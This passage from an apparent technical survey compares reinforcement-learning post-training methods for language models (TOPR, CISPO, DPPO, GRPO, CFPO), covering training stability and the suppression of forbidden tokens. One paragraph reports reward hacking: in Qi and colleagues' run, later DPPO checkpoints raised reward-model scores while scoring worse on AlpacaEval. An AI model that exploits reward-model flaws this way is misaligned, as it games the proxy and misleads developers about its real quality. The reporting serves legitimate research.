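TOPR weights its penalty by the probability ratio of the whole completion, which creates a weakness that the single-action example does not show. If every token in a 100-token completion becomes 5% less likely, the completion's ratio falls to 0.95^100, or about 0.006. The penalty then has less than 1% of its original strength, although the decisive token has lost only 5% of its probability. PPO would still push that token down at nearly full strength.

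Evidence conflicts on whether fading alone keeps training stable. In MiniMax's test on a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO's score on a mathematics competition in half as many steps. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a comparison in which CISPO reached the best long-run performance of several recent algorithms. But Lei and colleagues saw CISPO collapse on an 8-billion-parameter model, with both fresh and delayed samples. Entropy rose sharply in those runs, whereas it fell when Qi and colleagues removed only the lower edge for rare tokens. CISPO also collapsed in some of Qi and colleagues' tests.

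The cap on the weight may be part of the problem. In Qi and colleagues' stability tests, runs with a cap of 3 failed sooner than runs with no cap. They suspect the cap mostly weakens the signal from rare tokens, whose ratios vary most. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes another variant that reduces penalties faster than rewards, because penalties spread probability over many irrelevant tokens. This variant might be more stable, but it would suppress a forbidden token more slowly.

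### Training on human feedback

Most of these experiments used problems with checkable answers, but two groups also trained on human feedback, which is closer to how developers discourage harmful answers. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-It on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and rated answers, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Anthropic's data about helpfulness and harmlessness. In both cases, the reward model's score rose faster with DPPO than with GRPO and ended higher.

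Another run with the Qwen model, this time on UltraFeedback, suggests that raising the reward faster doesn't always produce a better model. After 150 steps, the reward was 51.3 with DPPO and 36.7 with GRPO. DPPO's model also did better at that point on AlpacaEval 2.0, an outside test of open-ended answers, with a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9% against 77.1% for GRPO's. DPPO's reward had reached 70.3 by step 450, but later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model.

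*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) tested a tighter limit by applying SPO's quadratic penalty to language models. Despite its name, the method, CFPO, restrains a penalised token more than clipping does. If a forbidden token's probability fell past the limit, CFPO would partly restore it.

With all other settings the same, training Llama-3-8B on human feedback lowered its average score on six general tests from 60.3% to 53.1% with clipping and to 57.7% with CFPO. Its score on a test of precise instruction-following fell from 59.6 to 47.0 with clipping and to 55.6 with CFPO. Clipping also led to longer and longer answers during training. In mathematics, CFPO stayed stable with more passes over each batch than GRPO did, and the two reached similar accuracy on most tests.

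This is good evidence that smaller updates protect a model's other abilities. But CFPO restrains every token in both directions, so the experiment can't show whether the protection depends on limiting penalties for rare tokens.

### Which penalties do the damage

Qi and colleagues came closest to answering that question by removing the limit and looking for the smallest part of it that training needed. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy on them. Each round had 512 answers and four gradient steps. Without the limit, accuracy rose and then collapsed, despite a very low learning rate.

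Qi and colleagues then blocked only updates on penalised tokens whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. This kept training stable, although such updates never made up more than about 0.5% of the total. Training did not stay stable when they raised the threshold to 0.8. They suggest that harsh penalties on tokens to which the model assigns high probability corrupt what it has learned.

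Only a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 or above can lose that much probability, so in the stable run every penalised token that started below 0.5 kept its gradient, however far its ratio had fallen. The instability therefore came mainly from common tokens, and PPO's limit on rare ones wasn't needed to prevent it, at least on this task.

This weakens the case for keeping the lower limit on a rare forbidden token. Unlimited penalties can damage other behavior by moving a lot of probability mass, which a rule like DPPO's guards against, or by penalizing old samples at constant strength, which a fading weight guards against. Entropy collapse remains a danger if the trainer removes the limit for every rare penalized token, but much less so if it removes the limit for only a few forbidden ones.

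A very large penalty is harder to make safe because, in GRPO, it also falls on the common words in a forbidden completion, which the model needs elsewhere. DPPO's mask would protect those words from the second gradient step onwards. Like clipping, though, it normally can't act on the first step, so a penalty of 1,000 could do its damage then.

A limit on the gradient norm would contain that first step. Le Roux and colleagues found that such a limit matters even with ordinary rewards of +1 and −1. With a threshold of 1.0, a method whose weights had no upper cap did as well as TOPR. When they raised the threshold to 100 and made 60% of the examples negative, the uncapped method's rate of bad reasoning rose from 12% before training to 31%, while TOPR still improved on the original model. However, a tight gradient limit also slows the removal of the forbidden completion, because it removes most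 of the extra effect of a large penalty.
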